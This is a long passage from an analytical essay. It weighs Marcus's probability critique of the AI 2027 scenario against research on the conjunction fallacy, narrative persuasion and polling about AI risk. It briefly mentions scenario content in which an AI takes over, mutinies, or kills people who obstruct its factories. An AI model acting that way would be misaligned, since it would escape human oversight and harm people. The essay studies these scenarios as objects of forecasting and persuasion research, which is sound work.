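Marcus described 5% as generous, "perhaps to the point of being ridiculous", but his answer depends almost entirely on that figure. The lower rows still give reason to doubt a long story taken literally. For an eight-step story to be more likely than not, each step needs a probability of about 92%, and *AI 2027* has far more than eight steps.

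Kokotajlo and Marcus agree that the scenario is extremely unlikely to happen exactly as written. Most readers want to know whether people will lose control of AI, and Marcus's calculation is much less informative about that.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Marcus assumed independence "for simplicity", but the assumption changes his answer enormously. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI research is easy to automate, in which case each of the eight steps has a 90% chance. If it is hard to automate, each step has only a 0.5% chance. Each step considered alone still has about a 5% chance, the figure Marcus used. But the chance of all eight is now about 0.05 × 0.9⁸, or 2.2%, about 550 million times his answer.

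Those numbers are invented, so the argument depends on whether the steps in *AI 2027* have a common cause. Steve Newman raised a version of this question about the intelligence explosion, and the AI Futures Project answered it in its round-up of reactions. The team had estimated that reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help and a year or so with it. Newman calculated that this required a 250-fold speed-up, and argued that every part of the research would have to speed up by about that much. He was applying Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slowest part of a job limits the whole. If 1% of the work stays at its old speed, the whole job can't go more than 100 times faster. Newman expected at least one such bottleneck.

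The team endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He asked Newman to imagine a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking at a thousand times normal speed. Those mathematicians could already do all the many different tasks in mathematics, so progress would be more than a thousand times faster. Similarly, an AI that beat the best human researchers at everything would simultaneously remove every bottleneck caused by a lack of human skill.

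Greenblatt accepted that computing power could still be a serious bottleneck, since AI researchers need chips to run experiments. He thought far better judgement about which experiments to run might make the same chips over 100 times as useful. He extrapolated this partly from his guess that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power about ten times as well as the median one. His reply addresses the obstacles that skill can remove. It is much weaker on the shortage of chips, and it doesn't address the political steps in the story, such as the committee's vote.

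### Other routes and later dates

Several different stories can also lead to the same outcome. Suppose people could lose control of AI in 40 ways, each with a 0.5% chance, and no two can both happen. The total chance is 20%, and disproving one story lowers it by only half a percentage point. Marcus says his calculation applies if "the whole scenario unfolds as advertised". He then uses it to dismiss the chance that human-like creatures in glorified cages will have replaced everyone within ten years. That is fair for the creatures, since few other stories include them, but the calculation doesn't justify dismissing an AI takeover, which could happen in many other ways.

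Marcus also treats a delay as a failure. He correctly points out that if one unlikely development arrives late, everything after it moves back. But when he multiplies the probabilities, he counts a reliable AI agent that appears in 2028 instead of 2025 as a complete miss, even if the rest of the story then follows. His more modest conclusion, that *AI 2027* underestimates the time left by "years if not decades", is easier to defend than his asteroid comparison.

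The same arithmetic counts against the smooth path in *AI 2027*. The team gives a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest a 30% chance each, so if the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is only 34%. The team ended its list with "etc.", and with six such shocks the chance would be 12%. But a war over Taiwan would probably crash the market as well, and here too such dependence makes the story more likely. If the three shocks only ever came together, the chance of avoiding them all would be 70%.

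### Too many cautious guesses

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each one, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. Trump won, but that alone does not refute the estimate, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Silver should have given him higher chances at the later stages, because a candidate who had survived three stages would have shown that voters liked him.

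People can underestimate an event's probability by splitting it into stages and giving each stage a moderate probability because anything near 100% feels rash. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, someone who gives 80% to each of eight stages that should each get 95% will multiply them and estimate the event's probability at 17% instead of 66%.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith came close to what Marcus wanted in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He set out six premises, each conditional on the ones before, and assigned them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplying these gave him about a 5% chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. His premises mention no company or month, so many different stories could satisfy them. This makes his calculation a better guide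 to the danger than Marcus's, although it could still have the problem Yudkowsky described.

People can also err in the other direction, by giving each step too high a chance because the story makes sense. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) report in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that earlier studies had generally found that people's estimates of the chance of two events together tended to be higher than the chain rule allowed.

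### Linda, Mr F. and Poland

The best-known experiment in their paper is about a woman called Linda, and Marcus mentions it in his critique. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more probable, but 85% chose it. The two psychologists called this error the conjunction fallacy.

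They then tried to prevent the mistake by changing the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They also offered students a hypothetical $10 bet, and 56% chose the wrong option. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36% still made the mistake.

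Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well each description fitted Linda. Calling her a feminist improves the fit, so it makes the description seem more probable. When they removed the sketch and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone answered correctly.

Stories about the future rely more on causes than on character, and a problem involving causes produced the same error. The researchers asked about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the only change was to make the man over 55 an unrelated Mr G., whose age could not help explain Mr F.'s heart attack.

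Adding a motive had a similar effect. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked the possible conclusions by probability. Only 23% ranked "killed one of his employees" above "is a drug addict". When the statement included the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raises an event's judged probability most when it is reasonable but would not have occurred to people unprompted. The AI in the race ending of *AI 2027* has a motive of this kind, killing people because they are in the way of its factories. Specifying this motive excludes takeovers with any other motive, but it could easily make the story more believable.

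Experts made such mistakes too. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few large answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The forecasters also gave a higher probability to a 30% fall in American oil consumption together with a dramatic rise in prices (0.36%) than to the fall alone (0.22%).

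In *Conjunction Fallacy*, a LessWrong post, Yudkowsky applied the Poland result to futurism by asking readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. He also noted that the answers would have been consistent if people had read the first statement as "a suspension without an invasion", but nobody could have read it that way because each group saw only one of the two statements.

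Another innocent explanation is that the question alerted forecasters to a plausible way for relations to collapse. Professional forecasters hardly needed that reminder in July 1982, because Poland had been under martial law since December 1981. But if a forecaster had not thought about Poland until she read the question, she could then have put the chance of a suspension for any reason at 0.5% and reasonably given 0.47% to the invasion and suspension together. In that case, the other group would have made the mistake, by overlooking Poland.

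This second explanation is more plausible for many readers of *AI 2027*. Someone who has never considered how an AI might gain power by becoming a trusted adviser learns of this possibility from the race ending, and may be right to raise her estimate of the probability of a takeover. But she would be wrong to think this version is more likely than a takeover of any kind.

### Asking "how many?"

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer blamed much of the error on the wording of the question. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible or well supported, and Linda's story does support the idea that she is a feminist. He argued that researchers should instead ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers. In 1988 Klaus Fiedler found that this kind of question reduced the share of people making the error from about nine in ten to about two in ten.

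Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar with a version of the heart attack problem. When students were asked for percentages, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When students were asked for a number out of 100 men, 25% made this error, and the rate fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. But Tversky and Kahneman had less success reducing the error in the Linda problem. They also warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make them in ordinary life.

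Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the dispute as it stood in 1996. He sympathizes with Gigerenzer's approach, but much less with his wish to discredit Kahneman and Tversky's findings. Later results seem to support Collins's view. In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who had worked with Gigerenzer, published joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as referee. Asking for frequencies removed the effect under some wordings but not others, and the two men still disagreed about why. In 2021 Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people and found the effect again for Linda, but not for a second character called James.

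A reader can apply Gigerenzer's question to an AI scenario. Of 100 worlds that looked like ours in April 2025, in how many has an AI killed nearly everyone by the end of 2030? In how many has it done so after Chinese spies stole a model in February 2027 and a committee voted 6–4 to carry on? The second number has to be smaller. The comparison doesn't establish what the first number should be, and a gripping story could still raise the reader's estimates of both.

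### Imagining a future

Simply picturing an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some of the students to explain the result they had imagined made no further difference. Carroll concluded that people were judging by how easily the event came to mind.

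His second experiment gave less clear results. He asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record.

Larry Gregory and colleagues found in 1982 that imagining could also change behaviour. They asked some householders to picture themselves enjoying cable television and only told others about its benefits. About 47% of those who had pictured it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the rest.

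Imagining something can make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease spreading on their campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, while others read about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the disease made it seem more likely to those who had read about familiar symptoms and less likely to those who had read about vague ones. Much of *AI 2027* is about things nobody has seen, such as copies of a model sharing thoughts in neuralese, but these appear alongside spies, leaked memos and committee meetings, which are easy to picture. On this evidence, the familiar details could add more to the story's plausibility than the technical ones.

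Writers are the most exposed to this effect because they spend far longer imagining the future than their readers do. Yet Kokotajlo's median forecast shifted later by a year while his team was writing. It might have shifted further without the writing, but the writing did not keep him from changing his mind.

### Splitting a future into parts

People also tend to give an event a higher probability when it is divided into examples. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had various causes. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%. Naming specific causes had brought to mind deaths that students didn't think of when they saw only "natural causes".

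Tetlock tried something closer to scenario planning with political experts. He described it in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, and the economist Bryan Caplan summarises it in *Mind Wide Open*. Tetlock asked the experts to imagine many ways Canada might break up and many possible futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the different outcomes added to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added to 158%.

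The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot total 158%. If the exercise had inflated every estimate by the same proportion, an outcome that an expert now put at 50% should have been at about 32%. The experts also raised their estimates for things that then did not happen, so the exercise made them less accurate as well as inconsistent. Tetlock thought the vivid details of one future, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta moving closer to the United States, made it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

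"Foxes" who specialised in the subject were the worst affected. Tetlock's foxes draw on many ideas, while his "hedgehogs" see everything through one big theory. Foxes usually forecast better, but here hedgehogs were protected by their habit of dismissing odd possibilities. This is a problem for AI forecasting, because open-minded specialists are the natural people to consult about a scenario. Official sets of scenarios, such as GO-Science's five futures, could also mislead readers. Someone who reads all five could come away thinking that each is more likely than she did before, and because GO-Science gives no probabilities, nothing would alert her to the mistake.

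The remedy is to make the probabilities add up to 100%. Tetlock and his colleagues later warned about this error in the lessons on scenarios they gave volunteers training for a forecasting tournament.

Splitting an event into examples can also lower people's estimates of its probability. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that this happened when the examples were unusual. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease". A scenario with strange examples could therefore make an AI takeover seem less likely, which fits the reaction of people who found the ending of *AI 2027* too silly to take seriously.

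### Vivid evidence

There is surprisingly little laboratory evidence that vivid descriptions persuade better than dull ones. In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on vividness, meaning how concrete and emotionally interesting a description is, apart from the evidence in it. In most of the studies, concrete language and pictures had made little difference to people's judgements. Case histories had often outweighed statistics, but Taylor and Thompson suspected that this was because people are bad at using statistics. They also suggested that vividness might matter more when messages compete for attention, which rarely happens in a laboratory.

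A 1980 experiment by Robert Reyes and colleagues shows why the timing of the question matters. They asked people to judge a man accused of drunk driving. In the dull version of the evidence, he staggered against a table and knocked a bowl to the floor. In the vivid version, the bowl was full of guacamole, which splattered over a white shag carpet. Vividness made no difference to immediate verdicts, but two days later people leaned towards whichever side had the vivid evidence.

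Taylor and three colleagues later found that people expected vivid messages to persuade others even when they did not. Critics of *AI 2027* could be making the same mistake. Marcus admired how vivid it was and worried about how seriously people were taking it, but he gave no measure of how many people had changed their minds because of the writing.

In 2011 Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues found that vivid wording made a message more persuasive when it illustrated the main point, but could make it less persuasive when it described something else. The main point of *AI 2027* is that AI will speed up AI research and escape control. The mutiny illustrates this well, but the details about politicians may not.

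### Being absorbed in a story

In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied whole stories rather than single details. They developed a questionnaire to measure narrative transportation, a reader's absorption in a story. In four experiments with nearly 700 people, they mostly used a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs that fitted the story, such as the belief that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. In one experiment, they asked readers to circle any part that rang false, and the more absorbed readers circled less.

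The most important result for AI scenarios is that labeling the story as fact or fiction made almost no difference. Readers were about equally absorbed and came to similar beliefs either way. Citrini's disclaimer might therefore have done little to limit the memo's effect on absorbed readers, though it was still useful to anyone who later wanted to know what Citrini had claimed.

Most of this evidence is correlational, so people who already feared violent strangers could have found the story more absorbing. In one experiment, though, Green and Brock gave some people instructions that made them less absorbed, and those people were less influenced by the story.

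Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have found that stories have a real but modest effect on people's beliefs. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) found an average correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it. If half of all the people in a study agreed with the story, that would mean about 59% of those who had read it agreed, compared with 41% of those who had not. They also found no clear difference between fiction and non-fiction, which is what Green and Brock would expect.

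Those studies mostly compared a story with no story. In 2015 Simon Zebregs and colleagues instead compared stories with statistics, and found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on what people intended to do. In 2020 Traci Freling and colleagues similarly concluded from 61 studies that statistics were usually more persuasive, but that anecdotes were more persuasive when people felt emotionally involved, as with a severe threat to their own health. A story in which everyone dies in 2030 seems much closer to that kind of threat.

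Stories also stay in memory better than statistics. Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann (2024) showed people either a statistic about the reviews of a made-up product, such as a restaurant or a bicycle, or a story about one review. People judged the product immediately and again a day later. After a day, the effect of the statistics on beliefs had faded by 73%, compared with 32% for the stories.

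A statistic could therefore affect someone's estimate more than a story does at first, but less by the next day. If the statistic moved the estimate by 20 percentage points and the story moved it by 12, about 5 points of the statistic's effect and about 8 of the story's would remain after a day. Someone who reads both the mutiny in *AI 2027* and Alexander's remark that the story is roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario might weigh them sensibly that evening, but is later more likely to remember the mutiny than the remark.

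### A long story with footnotes

None of these experiments used a scenario as long or detailed as *AI 2027*. Tversky and Kahneman's scenarios were a sentence long, so people could see both events at once. *AI 2027* takes hours to read and contains hundreds of claims, and no reader keeps them all in mind while judging the ending. That could strengthen the conjunction fallacy, because readers would have to judge the story by its coherence. It could also weaken the fallacy, because each odd detail might make readers doubt the story.

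The footnotes could also make the story either more or less convincing. Readers who stop to open a supplement on computing power are probably less absorbed in the story, and so more likely to notice the gaps that Marcus found. But others might trust the story more just because it has footnotes, without reading them. Exact figures can also increase trust, because people often take precision as a sign of expertise.

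The Poland experiment would be the easiest to adapt. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one sentence about an AI takeover, a page of arguments for it, *AI 2027* without its footnotes, or the full version. Everyone would then estimate the chance of a takeover by any route and the chances of the alternatives, with the answers adding up to 100%. The page of arguments would need to contain every cause and mechanism in the story, so that any remaining difference came from the storytelling rather than new information. Since the guacamole detail had an effect only after two days, the researchers should also ask again a month later.

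## What AI scenarios and warnings do to opinion

No published experiment appears to have tested how *AI 2027*, or any video about it, affects people's beliefs. Researchers have tested shorter warnings about AI, such as headlines, articles and a public lecture. Most of these warnings made people somewhat more worried straight afterwards, but there is very little evidence on how long the worry lasts.

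### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares people's views before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard, where Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and put counterarguments to him. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

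About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints.

The 20-point shift in the median makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and 6 gave a lower one. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved more because the answer ranges were wide, so a few people moving from one range to the next were enough to shift it by 20 points.

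The people who had known least about the subject moved most.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All these groups began with similar estimates, so the event left newcomers more worried than the experts. The experts may have already taken the arguments into account or seen weaknesses that newcomers missed. Only two experts changed their answers, so the fall in their group's estimates could easily be chance.

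The study had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they should after an hour of argument, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if people who were not persuaded were more likely to leave early, the true rise was smaller. One of the study's authors co-wrote the book under discussion, and the other was on stage with him.

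The audience was also unusually concerned about AI risk. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. A more sceptical audience might have shifted more, because fewer people already agreed, or might have dismissed the talk.

### Shorter warnings

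An earlier study of 500 Americans and Dutch people found a similar rise. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction went from 13.5% to 20.3% after they read an article or watched a video about the danger, according to the forum post *Paper Summary*. Videos had a larger effect than articles. The researchers did not check how long the effect lasted.

In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are weak evidence that opinions changed, because people were judging their own change of mind. Someone who was already worried could easily say the material had made them more worried even if it hadn't.

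Counterarguments may cancel much of the effect. AI Impacts, a research group, showed arguments about AI risk to about 570 people. Those who saw only the arguments raised their estimates of the risk by 1.3% on average. Among those who also saw counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The size of the shift also depended on whether people answered by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button. These results come from a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, the effect of *AI 2027* on readers' opinions depends a lot on whether they also read its critics.

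Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether the wording of a text matters apart from its content. They gave people seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half of these people read a version with human-like language, such as the statement that nobody understands how the models "think". The others read the same material without that language, so the statement became that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". After the researchers dropped those who failed a reading test, the sample was 815 people, including a separate group of 97.

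The human-like wording did not substantially change people's views on questions such as whether humans could lose control of AI or whether AI would replace doctors. After reading excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI, the separate group thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change versus no change. The data fit a change about 37 times better than no change for safety testing, and about 147,000 times better for the effect on society.

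The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive. People who had just read about catastrophe had a worse opinion of AI in general, but it was unclear whether they feared the catastrophe more. A real change would have been harder to detect because the group was small and answered different questions about control before and after reading. Hou and colleagues also compared this group only with its own earlier answers, not with the people who had read neutral texts.

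The result is relevant to Marcus's complaint that *AI 2027* moves from technical shorthand to describing AI as having desires. If Hou and colleagues are right, what Agent-4 does in the story should affect readers more than the words used to describe its motives. But the passages in their study that described AI in human-like terms were neutral explanations of how the technology works, and the same words could have more effect in a story about a mutiny.

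### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics of AI warnings worry that people who read about extinction will care less about biased software, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in 2024 in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

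The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Their effect on concern about immediate harms was less consistent. In February, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. In May, readers thought those harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. In the larger June experiment, readers thought they would matter more, but only by 0.11 points, which is small enough to be chance.

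The May result just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so without a correction, a 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average even if none of the effects existed.

The experimental data count against the idea that reading about extinction makes a person much less concerned about present harms. A person can rate both dangers highly, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and an afternoon spent on superintelligence can't be spent on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas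 for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow budgets and committee hearings over several years.

People in all of Hoes and Gilardi's groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Travis M. similarly found in *What's scaring people about AI?* that, of 16 possible concerns, people worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Only 2.4% of participants were more worried about themselves than about society.

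### Stories about the reader's own life

*AI 2027* is mostly about executives, spies and officials, so it gives most readers little idea of how their own lives would change. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead built an AI system that asks a person about her circumstances, writes the opening of a story in which some event affects her, and suggests the next few words whenever she pauses while continuing it.

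The two experiments were about topics other than AI risk. In one, with 1,007 Americans, some participants spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a specialist after cuts to medical training grants. In the other, with 894 people, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants read an expert-written story about the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

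Writing a personal story about a risk made it feel closer than reading someone else's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. A difference of 0.38 means that the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 65% of readers did.

The effect on policy views was much less consistent. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the readers and by 0.67 compared with those who wrote about something else. Support for science funding rose by only 0.16 and 0.10, and the second increase could be due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. They also changed the survey questions between the experiments, which might explain part of the difference.

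Opinion on AI might behave more like opinion on satellites, since Travis M. found no significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI. That could change quickly if the parties take opposite sides. As at Harvard, people who knew little about the subject tended to change their opinions more. The system can write an equally personal story about any future, likely or not, so feeling close to a risk is not evidence of how likely it is.

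### How many people *AI 2027* reached

AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 people watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reached many more people with *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a video of just over half an hour that retells the scenario. It had 8.9 million views by the end of 2025 and later passed 10 million.

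The film's view count doesn't show how many people watched it or changed their minds. The average view lasted about nine and a half minutes, or 29% of the film, so many people never reached the ending. YouTube also recommends videos to people who are likely to enjoy them, and those people may already have been worried about AI. About 4% of views led to a "like", but people can like a film without being persuaded by it. 80,000 Hours has no good data on who watched or whether they did anything differently afterwards.

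Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch ranked AI safety videos by multiplying watch time by ratings for the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and its alignment with what they thought viewers should hear. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* praises those three ratings but argues that viewer minutes are the wrong starting point if the aim is to get people to act. If one viewer leaves her job to work on AI policy and a thousand others watch for twice as long but soon forget the film, watch time doesn't show the most important result.

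Even a very persuasive video would barely affect national opinion. Suppose that 5 million of the views came from different American adults, about 2% of the adult population. That is probably a generous assumption. If these viewers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose by 12 percentage points, as the newcomers' did at Harvard, the national average would rise by about 0.2 points, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

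### What the polls show

Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. The AI Futures Project expects the share who name AI to reach 4% in 2027. The team said it expected so few because AI's most frightening abilities would be secret, and because the share naming any problem is hard to raise, even when that problem worries many people.

Gallup's results don't list AI separately. The nearest category, "advancement of computers/technology", was below 0.5% in every month from January to July 2026 except April, when it reached 1% (Gallup, 2026). In July, 28% of respondents named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration.

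Gallup gives a margin of error of 4 points for its July poll of 1,200 adults, but that applies to answers near 50%. For an answer near 4%, the margin is about 1.6 points, so the poll was precise enough to distinguish 4% from 1%. The categories are a bigger problem, because Gallup might count someone who fears losing their job to AI under "unemployment/jobs", which stood at 1% in July.

Gallup's question measures what comes to mind first, which is very different from how many people are worried. In August 2025, 71% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they were concerned AI would put too many people out of work permanently. People can therefore cite Gallup to argue that the public is indifferent to AI, or Reuters/Ipsos to argue that it is alarmed.

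The Pew Research Center has asked the same question for longer. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% in August 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025, two months after *AI 2027* was published. Most of the increase therefore came before the scenario, when people were trying chatbots and reading a lot of news about them. The June poll can't show the effect of the 80,000 Hours video, which came out the following month.

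### Two films

Two films about other disasters reached far more people than *AI 2027*, and researchers measured opinion around both. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles destroy Kansas City and survivors in nearby Lawrence die of radiation sickness. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed people across the country just before and just after the broadcast and found almost no change in opinions about nuclear policy.

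Most viewers of *The Day After* already believed that nuclear war would be horrific, so they learned little about that from the film. It also did not settle which policy to support. Someone terrified of Soviet missiles could want a treaty, or more American missiles to deter an attack. Right after the film, ABC aired a studio debate in which Secretary of State George Shultz defended the government's policy.

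The film may have had more effect on Ronald Reagan, who watched it at Camp David in October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that banned a class of missiles. Some people give the film part of the credit, but Reagan had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons long before he saw it, and the treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev. As with Vance, the leader's reaction is on record, but nobody can say what he would have done otherwise.

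The film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) shows climate change freezing New York within days, which is scientifically absurd. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after its release and found that 83% of those who had seen it were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. People who already cared about the climate may have been more likely to see it, so the film probably caused only part of the gap. About a tenth of American adults saw it in cinemas, so even if it caused the whole gap, it would have raised the share of all adults who were concerned by only about one percentage point.

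Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned filmgoers in Norwich, England, before and after they saw the climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*. Afterwards, people were more worried about climate change and keener to act, but thought it less likely to cause extreme events. The absurd plot may have made the real danger seem fictional too. If *AI 2027* has the same effect, people who find its ending ridiculous could become more anxious about AI while thinking a takeover less likely.

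*The Day After* is probably a poor guide to how AI scenarios affect opinion in one respect. Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for 38 years when it aired in 1983, but many people today have never thought about losing control of AI. The newcomers at Harvard suggest that such people can change their views a fair amount in an hour.

### A trial of *AI 2027*

The experiment described at the end of the previous section would separate the effect of the storytelling from that of the arguments. To test how the scenario affects the public, researchers would also need to measure what people want governments to do and whether people themselves take any action.

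Researchers could randomly assign people to read *AI 2027*, watch the video, or read an equally long story about something else. Another group could read *AI 2027* and then a good reply to it, since the AI Impacts result suggests that a reply could have a large effect. The video would not necessarily have the most influence. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment in international relations, compared an AI-generated video with three text formats, with or without pictures, and the video did not produce the strongest emotional reactions.

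Participants would estimate the chance of losing control of AI, rate their concern about present harms, and say whether America should slow down. They would separately say whether it should get further ahead of China. Marcus's charge that the scenario encourages a race depends on the answer about China, which none of the experiments above reports. The researchers could then offer each participant a small bonus to keep or give to an AI safety charity, and repeat all the questions a month later.

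The analysis should include people who give up halfway. If half of those assigned to *AI 2027* finish it and raise their estimates by 10 points, while the others give up and don't change theirs, the group's average rises by 5 points. That is a fair measure of the effect of asking someone to read the story. Comparing only the finishers with the control group would mix the story's effect with any existing differences between people who finish long stories about AI and people who don't.

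The trial would need about 1,570 people in each group at the final survey to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If a third drop out during the month, the researchers would have to recruit about 2,350 for each group, or 9,400 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that, but their participants had only a few headlines to read.

### What changes experts' minds

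Experts have changed their forecasts mainly in response to new AI systems, and much less to arguments. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had been struck by how much the latest chatbots could do. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award, also became much more worried after ChatGPT appeared.

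Surveys of AI researchers show a similar pattern in predicted dates, but not in estimates of danger. In 2022 Katja Grace and colleagues found that researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was 2047. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster was 5% in both years. The mean in 2023 was 16.2%, because a minority of researchers gave much higher estimates.

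In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, tested how argument affects forecasts. It had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, debate the chances of human extinction for months. Participants could win money for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. The debate hardly narrowed the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

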